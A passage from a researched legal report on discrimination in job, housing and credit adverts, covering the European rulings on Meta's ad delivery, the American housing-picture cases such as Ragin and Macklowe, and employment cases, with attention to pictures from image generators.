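Two European equality bodies have ruled on how Facebook delivers job adverts. Both cases arose from tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed adverts for real vacancies in six countries. According to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, men made up 91% of the audience for its mechanic adverts. Adverts for preschool teachers went mainly to women. The American broadcaster KVIA reports that the investigation led to four complaints from the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes.

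On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated on grounds of gender in showing job adverts to Dutch users, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains. Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. According to Dotto's (2025) *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the institute also said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

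France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It called the different treatment of men and women indirect discrimination and recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make their job adverts non-discriminatory, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta had three months to act. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the company rejected the ruling in early November.

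Neither decision depended on who was pictured in the adverts. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Agency in October 2026 that the Global Witness adverts had used gender-neutral pictures and wording. The decisions therefore support the claim that delivery can be discriminatory, but not the claim that a picture of a male engineer caused the discrimination. They were directed at the platform, not at an employer who had bought an advert.

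### The American settlement

The US Department of Justice sued Meta over how it delivered housing adverts, and they settled in 2022. The settlement resolved allegations and isn't a court's finding that Meta discriminated. It required a system to make the audience that sees a housing advert more closely match the audience eligible to see it.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how this variance reduction system works. Meta first calculates each group's share of all the adverts that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days. This is the eligible ratio, $e_g$. It then measures the group's share of the times that users saw this particular advert, the delivery ratio $d_g$. The variance is half the total gap:

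$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% but the advert goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. The system then changes Meta's bids to reach more men, fewer women or both. It does not receive any individual's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, the result is no different from using those characteristics directly.

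The settlement required 91.7% of housing adverts shown at least 1,000 times to have a variance by sex of no more than 10%, and 81.0% to meet the same limit for race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, which introduces some error.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but the targets and the outside reviewer's checks apply to housing. Even if job adverts had to meet the same limits, they could still be noticeably skewed. Kaplan and colleagues found an average gap of 10.5 points between job adverts with Black and white faces. If the eligible ratio lay halfway between the two, each advert would have a variance of about 5%, well inside the 10% limit.

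Imana and colleagues also ran pairs of identical adverts, one with Meta's system and one without it. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement's definition counts showings, not people, so a platform could improve its score by showing an advert repeatedly to the same few women, or by showing it to fewer men, without reaching any more women. Imana and colleagues tested another method, which splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's system.

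### Measuring real applications

No published experiment appears to have measured how generated pictures change the number or mix of people applying for real jobs. The closest evidence concerns earlier steps, such as whether people find a company attractive or see its advert. A change in attractiveness need not produce an equal change in applications, because a person who needs work may well apply to a company whose pictures they dislike.

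An employer could test this by randomly showing each visitor to its careers page one of two sets of pictures and counting who applies. Running the two sets as Facebook adverts would be less informative, because the platform might show them to different people. The employer could not then tell whether the pictures had changed who saw the adverts or how people responded to them.

The test would also need a lot of applicants. Suppose women make up 20% of applicants with one set of pictures, with share $p_1$, and 25% with the other, with share $p_2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of applications needed for each set is

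$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

That makes about 2,180 applications in total, which a large employer might receive in a few weeks and a small one might not receive in years. A rejected applicant trying to prove the effect in court would need data on as many applications, usually without access to the employer's records.

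## When pictures indicate a racial preference: American housing and credit adverts

Under American housing law, a claimant does not have to prove that an advert changed who applied, because the Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits the discriminatory advert itself. The Act's advertising clause, 42 U.S.C. 3604(c), applies to anyone who makes, prints or publishes an advert for the sale or rental of a home, or causes someone else to do so. An advert is unlawful if it "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex", disability, family status or national origin, or an intention to discriminate in one of these ways, but the clause does not cover age.

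An advert indicates a preference when it suggests that one group is wanted or unwanted. Other American statutes use similar wording, but the housing cases deal most fully with whether a picture can indicate a preference.

### The ordinary-reader test

Courts decide what an advert indicates by how an ordinary reader would understand it, whatever the advertiser intended. A federal appeals court applied this ordinary-reader test in *United States v. Hunter* in 1972 to adverts containing the phrase "white home". The phrase made that case easy, but a photograph of a white couple on a balcony is harder to judge because it doesn't state who may rent the flat.

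The leading decision on pictures is *Ragin v. New York Times Company* (1991), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Four Black home-seekers and the Open Housing Center, a fair-housing group, sued the newspaper over property adverts it had published across twenty years. They alleged that the adverts had shown thousands of models, virtually none of them Black, and that the few Black people shown were usually maintenance staff, doormen, entertainers, sports figures, small children or cartoon characters. The courts refused the Times's request to dismiss the case before trial, so the appeal settled what the claimants would have to prove without deciding whether their allegations were true.

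The court's reasoning has four steps:

1. The statute forbids a message. An advert breaks the law if it suggests to an ordinary reader that a race is "preferred or dispreferred for the housing in question". The Times's lawyers had offered burning crosses and swastikas as examples of unlawful adverts, and the court called this view "intolerably narrow".
2. The claimant does not have to prove intent. Evidence of what the advertiser meant can help to show what an ambiguous advert conveys, but an advert that puts off Black readers is unlawful even if its creator had no racial motive.
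3. Models can carry the message. Congress banned all expressions of racial preference in housing adverts and made no exception for pictures. Advertisers aim at particular groups, sometimes racial ones, and an ordinary reader may notice from the models which group an advert is aimed at.
4. Repetition strengthens the message. An advertiser that uses many models, or advertises often, has more chances to include everyone, so readers can infer more from a group's absence.

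The court then described two extremes. An advert with a single model or couple of one race, run only two or three times, would normally be outside the statute. A housing complex would have difficulty defending itself if it advertised several times a week for a year, with numerous white models as residents and Black models as doormen or custodians. Most real disputes will fall between these extremes. The court's ordinary reader is "neither the most suspicious nor the most insensitive of our citizenry". This standard excludes some extreme reactions but sets no limit on the number of adverts.

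The court sided with the Times on one important point, refusing to consider adverts from different advertisers together, even though it accepted that the alleged twenty-year pattern might have been a powerful cause of segregation. Each violation had to be based on an individual advertiser's own material.

### The Cincinnati case

Later in 1991 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Ohio, dismissed a very similar complaint in *Housing Opportunities Made Equal Inc v. Cincinnati Enquirer Inc*. A fair-housing group had sued a newspaper in Cincinnati, where 34% of the population was Black. The group alleged that nine of the about 1,000 adverts with models in the Sunday property section over roughly two years included a Black person.

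The court held that an advert with a small number of white models, published once, cannot support a claim on its own. The claimant must allege that the advertiser had the opportunity to include other groups, either because the advert showed many people or because the advertiser ran many adverts. Like the Second Circuit, the court refused to hold a newspaper liable for the combined effect of adverts from unrelated advertisers.

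The two decisions differ less than their outcomes suggest. The Cincinnati group's lawyers had told the court that their claim relied entirely on the use of white models and did not depend on repetition by any one advertiser, which left them with only the two weakest versions of the argument. The Sixth Circuit said that a newspaper could still be liable for a series of all-white adverts from one advertiser, or for a single advert with a large all-white cast. A landlord who ran such a series in Ohio would therefore have little reason to feel safer than one in New York.

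Judge Damon Keith dissented. He objected that the statute sets no minimum number of models and that the majority had invented one without saying what it was. He thought a jury should decide whether an advert with a few white models indicates a preference. He also thought the majority was inconsistent. He argued that if several adverts from one landlord can together convey a message that none conveys alone, so can several adverts on one page, and that the statute makes publishers liable in their own right.

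Keith's argument is convincing about readers, who see the whole page, but less so about individual advertisers, who don't control what others submit. The majority's rule leaves a gap that matters more with image generators. If fifty landlords use the same generator and each publishes one picture of a white couple, a property website could show almost nobody but white couples, and nobody would be liable for the overall pattern under either decision.

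### Free speech, vagueness and quotas

The Times argued that renting out flats is lawful, so the Constitution's protection of free speech should cover adverts for them. The Second Circuit relied on *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on sorting job adverts into separate columns for men and women. Commercial speech that furthers an illegal activity has no constitutional protection, and racial discrimination in housing is illegal. The Times called this reasoning circular, because the same Act banned both the discrimination and the adverts. The court replied that it would be circular only if someone doubted Congress's power to ban housing discrimination, and the Times did not dispute that power.

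The free-speech objection was more successful in Cincinnati, where the claim relied on the combined effect of adverts that were each lawful. The Sixth Circuit thought the link between a general impression of unfriendliness and any particular home was too weak to justify making newspapers police the racial mix of their pages. It also asked which benchmark a newspaper should use: the local population, its subscribers or the people who could afford the homes. Keith answered that any reasonable figure would do when fewer than 1% of adverts showed a Black person, which is a good answer for such an extreme case but not much help with a moderate one.

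The Second Circuit answered the objection that the "ordinary reader" test was vague by comparing that reader to the "reasonable man" courts have long used to judge negligence. The comparison is fair, but it leaves an advertiser with ten pictures of white tenants unsure whether they indicate a racial preference. The Times also claimed that it could not monitor adverts for racial messages, but the court pointed out that the newspaper already screened them for deception, fortune-telling and bad taste.

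The Times's last major objection was that the test would lead to racial quotas. The court distinguished models from people competing for jobs or university places. Advertising is a "make-up-your-own world" in which the advertiser already chooses everyone's race, hair and clothes, so including a Black model to avoid a message of exclusion introduces no new kind of decision. (Choosing models by race can raise legal problems of its own, especially in employment.)

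### The Macklowe trial

The same claimants also sued individual landlords. One of these cases, *Ragin v. Harry MacKlowe Real Estate Co., Inc* (S.D.N.Y. 1992), went to trial in the federal district court in Manhattan, and its facts are unusually close to those of a generated campaign. Between May 1986 and December 1988, the company ran 34 large adverts with models in the New York Times for two luxury apartment buildings. Every model was white. Most of the adverts for one building showed a single person, such as a skier or a woman on a beach, but one showed a cinema audience of 75.

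The judge found no intent to discriminate. Nobody had asked for white models, and the landlord said nothing to its agencies about race. It judged the pictures on form, activity, interest and impact. The models came from stock photographs that also included people of other races, except for the cinema audience, who were employees of the landlord and its advertising agency.

Some evidence also supported the landlord. About 9% of the tenants in one building were Black, compared with 6.57% of New York households earning over $50,000. Two Black tenants testified that they had noticed no racial message in the adverts they had seen. The judge accepted the tenant figures as evidence about intent but not about what the adverts conveyed, and gave the two tenants' testimony little weight because they had seen only a few of the adverts. The expert testimony favoured neither side, and neither side had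 commissioned a survey.

That left the judge with the adverts themselves and the non-binding verdict of an advisory jury. He concluded that no advert showing one model or a small group would have been unlawful alone. But each claimant had seen the landlord's adverts at least fourteen times, always with white models, and an ordinary reader who had seen that many would infer that the landlord preferred white tenants. One claimant, Jerome Cuyler, testified that he attached little importance to the first advert but that repetition made it clear "this is not by happenstance".

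A rough calculation shows why the cinema advert mattered. If an advertiser picked people at random from a population that was 6.57% Black, a picture of two people would include no Black person about 87% of the time. For 75 people, the chance is

$$(1-0.0657)^{75} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. The court made no such calculation, and the 75 employees were not a random sample of New Yorkers. But a reader who sees 75 white faces has a much better reason to suspect a preference than one who sees two.

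The judge awarded far less than the jury had recommended:

| | Advisory jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four individuals | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| Open Housing Center | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Punitive damages | $62,500 | None |
| Total | $262,500 | $30,000 |

The judge kept the individual awards low because other advertisers' pictures and past experiences of racism had contributed to the claimants' distress, and none of the claimants had suffered severe or lasting effects. He refused punitive damages because the landlord had not acted maliciously or recklessly. He ordered the landlord to stop publishing adverts that indicated a racial preference, but declined to set the proportion of Black models.

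In *Luther M. Ragin, Jr. v. Harry Macklowe* (1993), the Second Circuit appeal court upheld liability and damages, and sent the question of lawyers' fees back to the trial court. It confirmed that claimants do not need a survey, an expert or proof of a discriminatory effect, because a judge or jury can look at the adverts and apply common sense. This makes a claim cheaper to bring and its outcome harder to predict.

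Cases under this test have rarely gone to trial, and the Macklowe judge could find only two earlier ones in the country. One was *Saunders v. General Services Corp.* (1987), about a company's brochure for its apartment complexes. The brochure showed more than 68 people, almost none of them Black. The company lost, and the claimant received $2,500 for distress. *Spann v. Colonial Village* (1990), an appeal in Washington, D.C., mostly concerned whether a claim had been filed too late. The court thought it highly unlikely that one advert with only white models could break the law by itself, but said that older adverts could help to show what the recent ones conveyed.

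Other disputes have ended in settlements. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FHJC v. Esplanade Venture Partnership* describes a 2014 settlement, also covering religion and disability, in which a housing provider agreed to use more diverse models in its advertising.

### Who can sue

The Macklowe claimants did not have to be looking for a flat when they saw the adverts. More recent decisions in Manhattan have required readers to show more. In *Newkirk v. Douglas Elliman, Inc* (S.D.N.Y. 2024), a Black woman with a housing voucher sued a property company over its agents' conduct and its adverts. The judge held that someone who reads a discriminatory advert must also show a personal injury, which can include substantial insult or distress. He noted that the Macklowe claimants had proved distress, whereas Newkirk had not claimed any from the adverts.

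Newkirk's complaint was about income and credit requirements, not pictures, but the rule applies to both. The judge allowed her to amend the claim, but by March 2025 a federal judge had dismissed the case permanently, according to Inman's *Fair Housing Suit Against Elliman, Agents Dismissed With Prejudice* (2025).

The requirement probably won't stop someone whom a campaign has upset from suing, but it makes it harder to sue over a collection of adverts without having suffered any harm. Claimants must also sue within two years, and judges in New York are reluctant to extend that limit by treating separate events as one continuing violation.

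### When software picks the faces

In 1991 the Second Circuit thought that the Times, in complaining about vagueness, was assuming either that publishers could not spot racial messages or that models were selected entirely at random. It called the second assumption "baseless", since advertisers controlled every detail of their pictures. An image generator's default output comes closer to random selection, because a letting agent who asks for "a tenant relaxing in a modern flat" may well not have thought about race at all.

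The generator's randomness still doesn't help the agent. If a generator drew white people 96% of the time, about the rate in Balestri's audit, a set of 24 independent pictures would have about a 38% chance of showing only white people ($0.96^{24} \approx 0.38$). Balestri did not test prompts about tenants, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how easily software can produce the repetition that strengthens a racial message.

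The court also anticipated that an advertiser might testify, "Gosh, I didn't notice until this trial" that the tenants were all white and the custodian was Black. It said a jury could disbelieve this or treat it as an unconscious expression of racism. An agent who had saved a neutral prompt would be more believable. Being believed would help the agent avoid punitive damages, as it helped Macklowe, but it would not prevent liability, because the test does not depend on intent. Somebody at the agency also presumably looked at the picture before publishing it, as Macklowe looked at the layouts his agencies proposed.

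The agent's best defence is probably that readers may not see a racial preference in generated pictures. The Second Circuit reasoned that human models can convey a preference because people know that advertisers aim at particular groups. If readers learn that image software often draws white people by default, they may infer less about the landlord's preference from an all-white set of pictures. Labelling the people as synthetic could strengthen this argument.

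For now the defence looks weak. Many readers will not know that a picture is generated, and those who do can still see that the landlord kept publishing pictures of the same kind of person. If a landlord carried on after a complaint, readers could reasonably conclude that it was content with the pattern, however it began.

### Credit and businesses open to the public

A separate rule, Regulation B, applies to lenders and implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Until 2026 it forbade statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying for credit because of a protected characteristic, including age. This standard was close to the Second Circuit's broadest description of the housing test, which covered any advert that would discourage an ordinary reader of a particular race from answering it.

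The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, narrowed the rule in April 2026. Under CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statement is unlawful if the lender knows, or should know, that it would make a reasonable person believe the lender would refuse them or offer them worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The definition of a statement expressly includes photographs and videos. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging people outside the intended audience, although lenders still may not express a discriminatory preference to the general public. In its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB describes the new focus as statements of intent to discriminate, rather than those that merely create negative impressions.

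The same rule removed liability for disparate impact (indirect discrimination) from Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026 to overturn the changes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July. Written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

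The housing test is less vulnerable to this kind of change because it comes from the wording of the statute and court decisions. At the time of the New York and Cincinnati cases, the federal housing department asked in its guidelines for models who reasonably represented an area's majority and minority groups. The Second Circuit cited the guidelines only as additional support, so changing them would not by itself alter the test.

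Some state laws also cover adverts for public accommodations, such as hotels, restaurants and shops. New York's Human Rights Law, for example, forbids adverts to the effect that customers of a particular race are unwelcome. A hotel that showed only white guests would probably have a better defence under this wording than a landlord would under the housing statute, because suggesting that some customers are unwelcome goes further than suggesting a preference for others.

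### The example campaign as housing adverts

Suppose a letting agent, instead of an employer, had published the example campaign's 40 pictures over a year to advertise one apartment building in New York. The pictures would then show the 24 white men as tenants and the 16 cleaners and receptionists, mostly women or people with darker skin, as the building's staff.

This campaign is close to the Second Circuit's example of one that would be hard to defend. In one respect it is worse than Macklowe's, because it shows Black people in service jobs but not as residents, which Macklowe's adverts did not do. Neither the neutral prompts nor a diverse group of actual tenants would be a defence.

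The agent would have a better argument about frequency. Forty pictures in a year is less than one a week, whereas the court imagined several adverts a week. A reader who saw only three would have a weak claim. But if all 40 stayed on the building's website, every visitor could see the whole pattern at once, as with the brochure in *Saunders*. The agent would also be safer if the pictures advertised dozens of buildings for unrelated owners, since a court might treat them as different advertisers' material.

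The result would be less certain if most of the 16 in the staff pictures were white women, because the contrast between tenants and staff would then be mainly about sex. The statute covers sex, but these cases were all about race. The tenants' apparent age would add nothing to a claim under 3604(c).

If a few regular readers proved distress, the agent would quite likely lose, and the Macklowe awards suggest damages in the tens of thousands of dollars. Legal fees could easily exceed that. The Macklowe trial lasted fourteen days, and since 1989 courts have been able to make a losing defendant pay the claimant's legal fees even if the claimant could afford them.

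A mortgage lender that used the same 40 pictures to depict its borrowers and office staff would be in a stronger position under the 2026 rule. An applicant might well feel that the lender had other people in mind, but would also have to show that a reasonable person would expect a refusal or worse terms because of race, sex or age, which pictures alone could rarely establish.

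## Pictures in American hiring material

The housing cases matter to employers because Congress used almost the same words for job adverts. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. Its section 704(b) forbids employers to publish a job advert "indicating any preference, limitation, specification, or discrimination" on grounds of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (reproduced in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. Alexander*, 1968). Section 4(e) of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, applies the same wording to age.

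| | Housing, 3604(c) | Jobs, Title VII 704(b) | Jobs, ADEA 4(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an advert may not indicate | Preference, limitation or discrimination, or an intention to discriminate | Preference, limitation, specification or discrimination | Preference, limitation, specification or discrimination |
| Characteristics | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status, national origin | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Age |
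| Who must comply | Anyone who makes, prints or publishes the advert | Employers, employment agencies and unions | Employers, employment agencies and unions |

The extra word "specification" makes the job clauses slightly broader, since an advert can specify the kind of person required without stating a preference. But the job clauses bind fewer people and generally do not cover a newspaper that only carries an employer's advert. Title VII allows an advert to state a preference by sex, religion or national origin when the job genuinely requires it, but never by race.

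### The argument from the housing cases

Nobody disputes that the words of a job advert can break these clauses. The argument that pictures can do so too has four premises:

1. The job clauses forbid the same kind of message as the housing clause.
2. Courts judge a job advert by what it conveys to readers, whatever the employer intended.
3. The pictures are part of an advert that relates to employment.
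4. Readers who see only one kind of person doing a job will infer that the employer prefers that kind.

The similar wording is good support for the first premise. Congress passed the housing clause four years after Title VII, and the Second Circuit relied on a job-advert case, *Pittsburgh Press*, when it rejected the New York Times's free-speech defence. A court could still read the wording differently in Title VII, but the employer would have to give it a reason to do so.

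An age case from North Carolina supports the premise about readers. The Department of Labor sued an employment agency over adverts that used phrases such as "recent college grad", and wanted the court to treat certain words as unlawful wherever they appeared. Judge Craven (1975), in *Hodgson v. Approved Personnel Service, Inc*, held that whether a phrase is unlawful depends on its context. The agency could invite recent graduates in general to use its services, but it broke the law when it attached the same phrase to a particular job, because that implied that older people need not apply.

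In that case, people over forty made up 10.5% of those who responded to the agency's adverts for clerical jobs and 14% of those it placed in them. The trial court therefore rejected a separate claim that the agency discriminated in its referrals to employers, but many of the adverts were still unlawful. An employer with a fair hiring record could similarly have an unlawful careers page.

Under federal rules, an advert can also indicate a preference through something other than its wording. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) treats placing a job advert in a newspaper column headed "Male" or "Female" as expressing a preference based on sex. A picture is less explicit than a column heading, but it too surrounds neutral text with a cue about who belongs.

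Whether a picture is part of a job advert depends on where it appears. A picture directly above a vacancy clearly is, and one on a careers page that lists vacancies very probably is. A shop poster that advertises jeans and does not mention jobs is much harder to describe as an advert "relating to employment", even if some people who see it later apply to work there.

The weakest premise is that readers infer from the people pictured whom the employer wants. People in a housing advert represent the customers the landlord hopes to attract, so their race suggests whom the landlord wants. Readers may instead take the people on a careers page to be existing staff. A reader who sees ten male engineers might conclude that the company employs mostly men, as most engineering companies do, without concluding that it wants only men. Readers can more easily infer a preference about race if the local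 workforce is visibly mixed, and about age because engineers over forty are common.

Generated pictures weaken this defence. A company can say that a photograph of its own engineers shows the people who work there, but it can't say this about synthetic engineers, because it could have put anyone in the picture. However, readers who mistake the picture for a staff photograph will draw the weaker inference, and the legal test depends on what readers infer.

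No American court appears to have held an employer liable under either clause for its pictures alone. The known rulings concern words. In *State of Illinois v. Xing Ying Employment Agency* (2018), for example, an agency advertised its available workers as "Mexican". It argued that Title VII does not outlaw every mention of race or national origin, and that the adverts were aimed at employers, not workers. HR Daily Advisor, a trade publication, reports that the court relied on the statute's plain language and rejected both arguments. This suggests that judges will not narrow the clause to help an advertiser, although the case involved an explicit label rather than a picture of someone's face.

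An employer can reduce the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the advert. Peggy Mastroianni, a lawyer at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces both statutes, wrote in a staff letter that adverts may always encourage men, women and members of all racial and ethnic groups to apply. Such a sentence would help most beside a single picture. Readers may well take it for standard small print if it appears with dozens of pictures of young white men.

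### Who can sue

Rejected applicants have the simplest position because they can challenge the rejection itself and use the pictures as evidence. In *Hailes v. United Air Lines* (1972), a federal appeals court held that people who never applied can sue over an unlawful job advert only if they had a real, present interest in that type of work and the advert effectively deterred them from applying. A retired engineer who merely finds a careers page insulting would fail this test.

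A person seeking compensation for the lost job has to prove more. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that people deterred from applying by an employer's known policy of discrimination can be victims of it too. But each of them has to prove that they would have applied if the employer had not discriminated. In that case, the government had already proved a pattern of discrimination in the company's hiring. A claimant whose only evidence is a set of pictures would have to prove the discrimination as well as its effect on her.

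Suppose a qualified engineer sees only young men on a careers page and leaves without applying. To win a lawsuit, she would need to persuade a court that she wanted such a job at the time, that the pictures conveyed a preference, and that she would otherwise have applied. Messages to a friend about the page or applications to rival firms that week would help. Most people in her position would have no such record, and many would not realise they had a claim.

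Claimants under either statute must first file a charge with the EEOC, generally within 300 days in New York. Title VII allows limited compensation for distress, whereas the ADEA mainly covers lost pay. If a picture upset someone because of her age but she lost no wages, she would have little to gain from a federal claim.

### Abercrombie & Fitch

Pictures have mattered more as supporting evidence in claims about hiring. In the best-known example, applicants and employees from ethnic minorities sued the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch in San Francisco on 16 June 2003, alleging a nationwide policy of preferring white people for sales jobs and the better shifts. In November 2004 the EEOC and a group of women brought related suits, and the court handled all three together.

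According to the EEOC's summary, Abercrombie built its marketing around a look it called "Classic All-American". The agency alleged that the company recruited mainly at largely white schools, colleges, fraternities and sororities, steered minority recruits into stockroom and night work, and dismissed women and minority staff when its representatives thought a shop had too many of them. MALDEF, a Mexican American civil-rights group that helped represent the claimants, added in its release *40 Million Payment, Detailed Plan for Diversity in Employment Discrimination Suit* (2004) that the company used visual media to promote the look to employees, customers and potential applicants.

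The pictures were therefore evidence of motive, because they showed what the company meant by its "look". The claimants also had evidence of how managers allegedly applied that look in recruitment, job assignments and dismissals. Without that evidence, they could have objected only to the company's choice of models.

Judge Susan Illston approved a settlement on 14 April 2005. Abercrombie admitted no liability and agreed to pay $40 million to the claimants (85% as compensatory damages and 15% as lost pay) and $7.85 million to their lawyers. The settlement covered women and minority applicants and employees going back to February 1999, including people who had "attempted to apply and were discouraged from applying". That wording includes deterred applicants only if they had tried to apply, so it leaves out people who were put off by a poster alone.

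Abercrombie also promised in the *Consent Decree*, the court order containing the settlement's terms, that its marketing materials "(taken as a whole)" would reflect the major racial and ethnic minority populations of the United States. The promise covered shop posters, shopping bags, magazines, the website and paid advertising. It did not require any particular poster to show a mixed group.

The claimants and the EEOC could enforce this promise in only two ways. If applications from a minority group were below a set benchmark after two years, they could argue that the marketing had helped discourage people from applying. Even if they won, the only remedy was to keep the benchmark in force longer. They could also cite the marketing if Abercrombie asked to end the settlement early. The decree gave nobody, including the judge, the "authority or ability to contest, challenge, alter, or seek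 to alter" the marketing or the choice of models.

Between 2008 and 2010 the two sides fought over the company's shop posters, most of which showed larger-than-life white models. The claimants and the EEOC argued that the posters deterred non-white applicants and served as a "hiring guide" for managers. They asked for an order requiring more diverse marketing, but the referee the parties had appointed to settle disputes refused, and so did the court.

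The refusal can probably be explained by the terms of the decree, which ruled out what the order would have done. If so, the defeat is weak evidence about whether the posters affected applicants or managers. It does show how highly Abercrombie valued control of its pictures, since the company accepted hiring benchmarks, an outside monitor and 25 diversity recruiters but kept the final say over its models.

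In a separate dispute, *Gonzalez v. Abercrombie & Fitch Co.* (2011), Judge Illston quoted the referee's finding that application rates among Black and Latino people had risen steadily since 2005. By 31 October 2010, more than half of the company's sales staff, whom it called "Models", were not white. These figures seem to count against the claim that posters of white people drive minority applicants away, but they cannot settle the matter, because the recruiters and advertising aimed at minority applicants could have outweighed any effect of the posters.

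The referee did find that Abercrombie's selection criteria disadvantaged Black and Latino applicants, and that the company had not done enough to look for alternatives. He ordered a review of the criteria. The claimants wanted the court to make Abercrombie adopt new ones, but Illston held that the decree did not provide for this. Although Abercrombie was famous for its pictures, the referee's finding of disadvantage concerned how it chose among applicants.

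### Brochures full of young people

Plaintiffs in age discrimination cases have used pictures in a similar way. In 2016 a 53-year-old accountant sued the accounting firm PwC after it turned him down for an entry-level job. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, his complaint cited recruitment brochures full of people in their twenties. It also alleged that PwC filled entry-level jobs through a campus recruiting program that required a current college affiliation, and that it did not post those jobs on its website. The firm estimated that 80% of its employees had been born in 1980 or later. PwC denied discriminating.

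The accountant alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. PwC sought dismissal of the disparate-impact claim, arguing that job applicants cannot bring one under the ADEA. Judge Jon Tigar disagreed and let it proceed, although federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago have taken PwC's view. The firm settled in 2020 for about $11.6 million, so no court ruled on what the brochures proved.

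The complaint would have been much the same without the brochures, because a scheme open only to people at college excludes most older applicants whatever the pictures show. With only the brochures, the accountant would have had to rely on the untested argument from the housing cases.

In 2017, the restaurant chain Texas Roadhouse agreed to pay $12 million to settle an EEOC age discrimination case. The agency said that the company's job applications showed employees in their teens or twenties, and that managers told some older applicants they would not fit in. It also said that only 1.9% of the chain's hosts, bartenders and servers were 40 or older, compared with 21% of people in similar jobs nationally. The company replied that its policies were job-related and necessary for the business.

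Because these cases settled, they don't show how much weight a jury would have given the pictures. Claimants' lawyers include pictures because statistics can show that a company hires few older people without showing why, and a brochure offers the jury a visible explanation. That explanation is less persuasive if nobody chose the faces. Abercrombie deliberately promoted a look, but an employer that used a neutral prompt can argue that its pictures reflect the image generator's tendencies rather than its own preferences. As with a landlord, that argument is weaker if the employer keeps using such pictures after a complaint.

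### The Facebook findings

In July 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken Title VII and the ADEA with job adverts on Facebook. *EEOC Says Facebook Job Ads by Seven Companies Discriminated* (Teachout, 2019) reports that four of them (Capital One, Enterprise Holdings, Edward Jones and Drive Time Auto) excluded older workers, and that the other three (Nebraska Furniture Mart, Renewal by Andersen and Sandhills Publishing) excluded both women and older workers.

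The findings concerned the adverts' language and audience settings, not their pictures. Reasonable cause is a finding the agency makes after an investigation, not a court judgment. The findings are relevant to pictures because the EEOC applied the old advertising rules to choices that readers of the adverts could not see. A woman outside the chosen audience would never have seen the advert, so she would never have learned from it that the employer preferred men.

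An employer's choice of audience is also stronger evidence than a picture, because somebody had to select "men" or an age range. Advert delivery falls between the two. If an employer lets everyone see its advert but Facebook shows a picture of a white engineer to fewer Black users, the employer has not deliberately excluded anybody, and the 2019 findings do not establish that it would be liable for how Facebook delivered the advert.

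### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A claimant who cannot prove that an employer preferred white men could instead try to show that its pictures had a disparate impact by reducing the number of women or Black people who applied. This claim was always difficult because it requires a lot of application data. It has also lost its most powerful potential supporter, the federal government, since an executive order of 23 April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The 2026 change to Regulation B is part of the same retreat from disparate-impact rules.

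In August 2025 a court closed a case about a long-standing decree on hiring for federal jobs. This is another sign of the retreat, but a weaker one than it looks. *Luevano v. Ezell* (Alpert and Vayda, 2025) explains that the claimants and the government jointly asked for this, and that the claimants agreed the decree had already expired by its own terms.

The executive order did not change Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into that statute in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. A private claimant can still file a charge with the EEOC, wait for a right-to-sue notice and go to court, even if the agency rejects the theory. In practice, claimants lose the EEOC's money, investigators and power to demand records. A rejected applicant with an ordinary lawyer would struggle to replace these, so the agency's retreat protects employers most in cases that depend on statistics.

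The order has little direct effect on the advertising clauses, which do not depend on disparate impact. It also does not affect claims of intentional discrimination, such as those against Abercrombie and PwC.

States can act as well. Illinois brought the *Xing Ying* case itself, and many states have employment laws that do not depend on federal policy. New York's Human Rights Law forbids job adverts that directly or indirectly express a limitation, specification or discrimination based on race, sex, age and other characteristics. This clause leaves out the word "preference", which makes the comparison with the housing cases less exact, but the word "indirectly" would help a claimant who relied on pictures. (Some states also have newer laws on the use of AI in hiring.)

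### The example campaign in New York

The example campaign's contrast between 24 young white men and its lower-paid staff would probably be unlawful in housing adverts. The employer faces less legal risk, but still enough to be a concern.

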